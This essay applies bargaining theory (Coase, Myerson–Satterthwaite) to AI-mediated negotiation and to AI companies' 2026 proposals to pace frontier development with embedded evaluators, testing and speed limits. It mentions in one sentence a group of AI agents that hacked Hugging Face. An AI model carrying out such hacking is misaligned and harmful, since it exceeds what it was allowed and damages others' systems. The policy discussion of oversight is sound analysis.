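Suppose using the street saves the truck driver $5, and avoiding the fumes is worth $8 to the residents. If the residents have a right to clean air, the driver would have to pay them at least $8 to save $5, so the driver takes another route. If the driver has a right to use the street, the residents can pay the driver $6 to stay away, which leaves both sides better off. The driver takes the other route in both cases, but who starts with the right determines whether the residents have to pay.

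At present, nobody would negotiate over this, because the total gain is only $3 and talking to the driver would take time worth more than that. Krier expects AI to reduce the cost of a negotiation from thousands of dollars in legal fees to pennies. If he is right, people could make many small deals that are now impossible.

Krier recognises that the starting rights matter more in practice than in the theorem. A poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute a field because he needs cash. Krier thinks democratic politics should decide who starts with which rights, and that courts would still have to enforce the deals. He also says bargaining can't deal with someone who wants to release a deadly virus.

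Housing is harder to negotiate than trucks because one person can block a deal that involves many. Suppose a new building is worth $1 million to a developer, and each of 50 homeowners would accept it for between $5,000 and $15,000, about $500,000 in total. If all 50 have to agree, each can hold out for more.

Krier suggests that each homeowner privately enter the lowest amount they would accept, and that software combine these amounts into one offer at the same price for everyone. He thinks homeowners would then do best by answering honestly. But if the price has to satisfy the most reluctant homeowner, she can raise it by asking for $18,000 instead of $15,000. The developer would still pay, since the total is only $900,000. Fixing the price in advance would remove her reason to exaggerate, but she would refuse a fixed price of $12,000, and a deal that would have created about $500,000 in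 value would fail.

### Why perfect bargainers miss good deals

The same thing can happen with only two people. Hovenkamp argues in *The Coase Theorem and Arthur Cecil Pigou* that Coase's faith in private bargaining blinded him to the problems of two-person markets. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that one of these problems has no complete solution.

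In their main example, a seller owns an object that a buyer might want. Each knows what it is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. Both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and the average difference is then 1/3, so if every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain would be

1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no system of bargaining can ensure a sale whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, if both people are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money. The difficulty is getting them to be honest about what the object is worth to them. One way would be to charge the buyer only what it is worth to the seller, and pay the seller what it is worth to the buyer. Neither could then get a better price by lying. But if the object is worth 0.7 to the buyer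 and 0.5 to the seller, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.7, and somebody else has to provide the other 0.2. The subsidy would average 1/6, which is as much as the average gain from trade.

Without a subsidy, the best possible system produces a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. If *g* is the difference between the values, the average gain is

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g*, from *g* = 1/4 to *g* = 1, which equals 9/64.

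This is about 84% of 1/6. Almost 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the trades with the smallest gains, so only about 16% of the total value is lost.

A simple game achieves this result. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. With all the values multiplied by $100, suppose the object is worth $50 to the seller and $70 to the buyer. If both play as well as possible, the seller asks for about $58 and the buyer offers $55, so they miss a trade that would have made them $20 better off in total. Two naive people who named their true values would have traded at $60.

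Perfect reasoning therefore causes the loss in this game. Smarter negotiators wouldn't add much. With a fixed price of $50, the trade would happen whenever the seller valued the object below $50 and the buyer valued it above $50. That would capture 75% of the possible gains, only nine percentage points less than the best bargaining system.

The loss is much smaller when many people are trading, because someone who asks for too much loses the deal to a competitor. This is one reason double auctions work so well. But a developer who wants to build on a particular street can only make a deal with the people who live there.

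Compulsion can also reduce the loss. The theorem assumes that people can refuse to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier work on systems that need no subsidy and miss no worthwhile trades, but leave some people expecting to lose by taking part. Krier's other remedy for holdouts is to tax homeowners on whatever value they claim for their property. At a rate of 1%, someone who claimed $10 million to block a building would owe $100,000 a year. This would discourage exaggeration, but only because a government could force people to pay the tax.

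### What AI could change

The theorem still applies when bargaining is faster. Two AI agents could finish negotiating in a millisecond, but if each was loyal to its owner, it would still hide how much the owner was willing to pay.

AI could help more by making values less private. The truck's agent can't plausibly claim that a detour costs $20 if the residents' agent can work out the distance and the price of fuel. Other facts are harder to establish. In *Can Coase or Pigou stop my friend from smoking?*, the environmental economist andresdeloera would like his friend Robby to give up the occasional cigarette. Paying Robby for each cigarette he doesn't smoke would require knowing how many he would have smoked otherwise, and neither friend can credibly share everything that a fair deal requires. If Robby let an AI observe his habits for a year, it might make a good estimate.

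An AI agent might also be able to prove one fact without revealing anything else. For example, it could show that a family's medical records mention asthma while keeping the rest private. FairBot similarly looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

However, if values are easy to prove, everyone is under pressure to disclose them. Sellers with the highest values would prove them to justify a high price. Buyers would then assume that a seller who offered no proof had a lower value, so sellers with the next-highest values would want to prove theirs too, and so on down. In the end almost nobody could keep their value private. More trades would happen, but a powerful company that knew how little a family would accept could offer a dollar more and keep nearly all the gain.

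Richer people might also have better agents, as a reader objected in a comment on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute. Krier suggests that governments could pay for a basic agent for everyone, as they do for public defenders. This would help, although public defenders don't always match the lawyers rich people hire.

Good rules might make some of the bargaining unnecessary. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a system of payments for harms such as pollution. Each company pays or receives an amount that depends partly on how its actions compare with the market average and partly on results that everyone can observe. Andrei and Garlappi prove that this can lead to an efficient outcome without anyone revealing private information. A regulator could adopt such a system without advanced AI.

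### AI companies try to slow down together

AI companies face a bargaining problem too. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company or country from slowing down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma.

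In September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and that a group of agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to work inside each company to check that it did.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement. In the meantime, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A Habermas Machine could hardly have found common ground much faster, but common ground wasn't enough to bring about laws or enforcement.

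On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block training or release |
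| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the same sort of access as employees |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help build the next one |
| Pacing | No training or release above certain levels of capability without matching progress on safety |

The wait would be 60 to 90 days. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable.

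Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it lasts only 14 days, though it could get longer. If a company trained a much better model every six months, a 14-day wait would let it use each model for research for about 92% of the time before the next one. A 90-day wait would reduce this to about half. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

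A company can ask for a longer wait than it adopts alone without contradicting itself. A fishing crew can sensibly vote for a strict quota and still exceed it until it becomes law. But the shorter wait shows that a company can slow down a little without an agreement, at least if it is ahead.

Obstacles remain even if every company wants to slow down. Each knows more than the others about how dangerous its models are and how much a delay would cost it, so each can exaggerate. Embedded evaluators would help, and AI could help them search training records, but only if the company let them in. Felstead (2026) warns that competition law might prevent companies from agreeing to pause, and paying rivals to wait would look very much like cartel behavior.

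Politicians and companies have also each asked the other to act. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state AI safety laws urged the companies to set up a pacing agreement immediately. Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support, and the only way to make every company comply is to "mandate it in law".

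David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. He argues that it would impose fixed costs that big companies can absorb but small ones can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close.

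The plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most start-ups. Sacks's argument works better for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, since it would face the full cost before it had their revenue. The exemption also has a drawback, because safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, worry about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

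The charge of capture fits the waiting period less well, because waiting takes time rather than a fixed amount of money, and the company with the best model loses the most by it. But if every company waits equally long, the leader stays in the lead. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. These are good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the details, but they don't show that the plan is wrong, since a necessary rule might also benefit the leading company.

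The politics of AI may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders want an AI bill, though the White House may resist.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If American companies made two new models a year and waited 90 days after each, while Chinese companies didn't wait, the American lead could shrink by as much as six months a year. A long slowdown would therefore require a deal with China. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay find in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* that when countries can't pay each other, their cooperation is generally inefficient. The United States could offer to relax its controls on exports to China, but Amodei wants to keep them.
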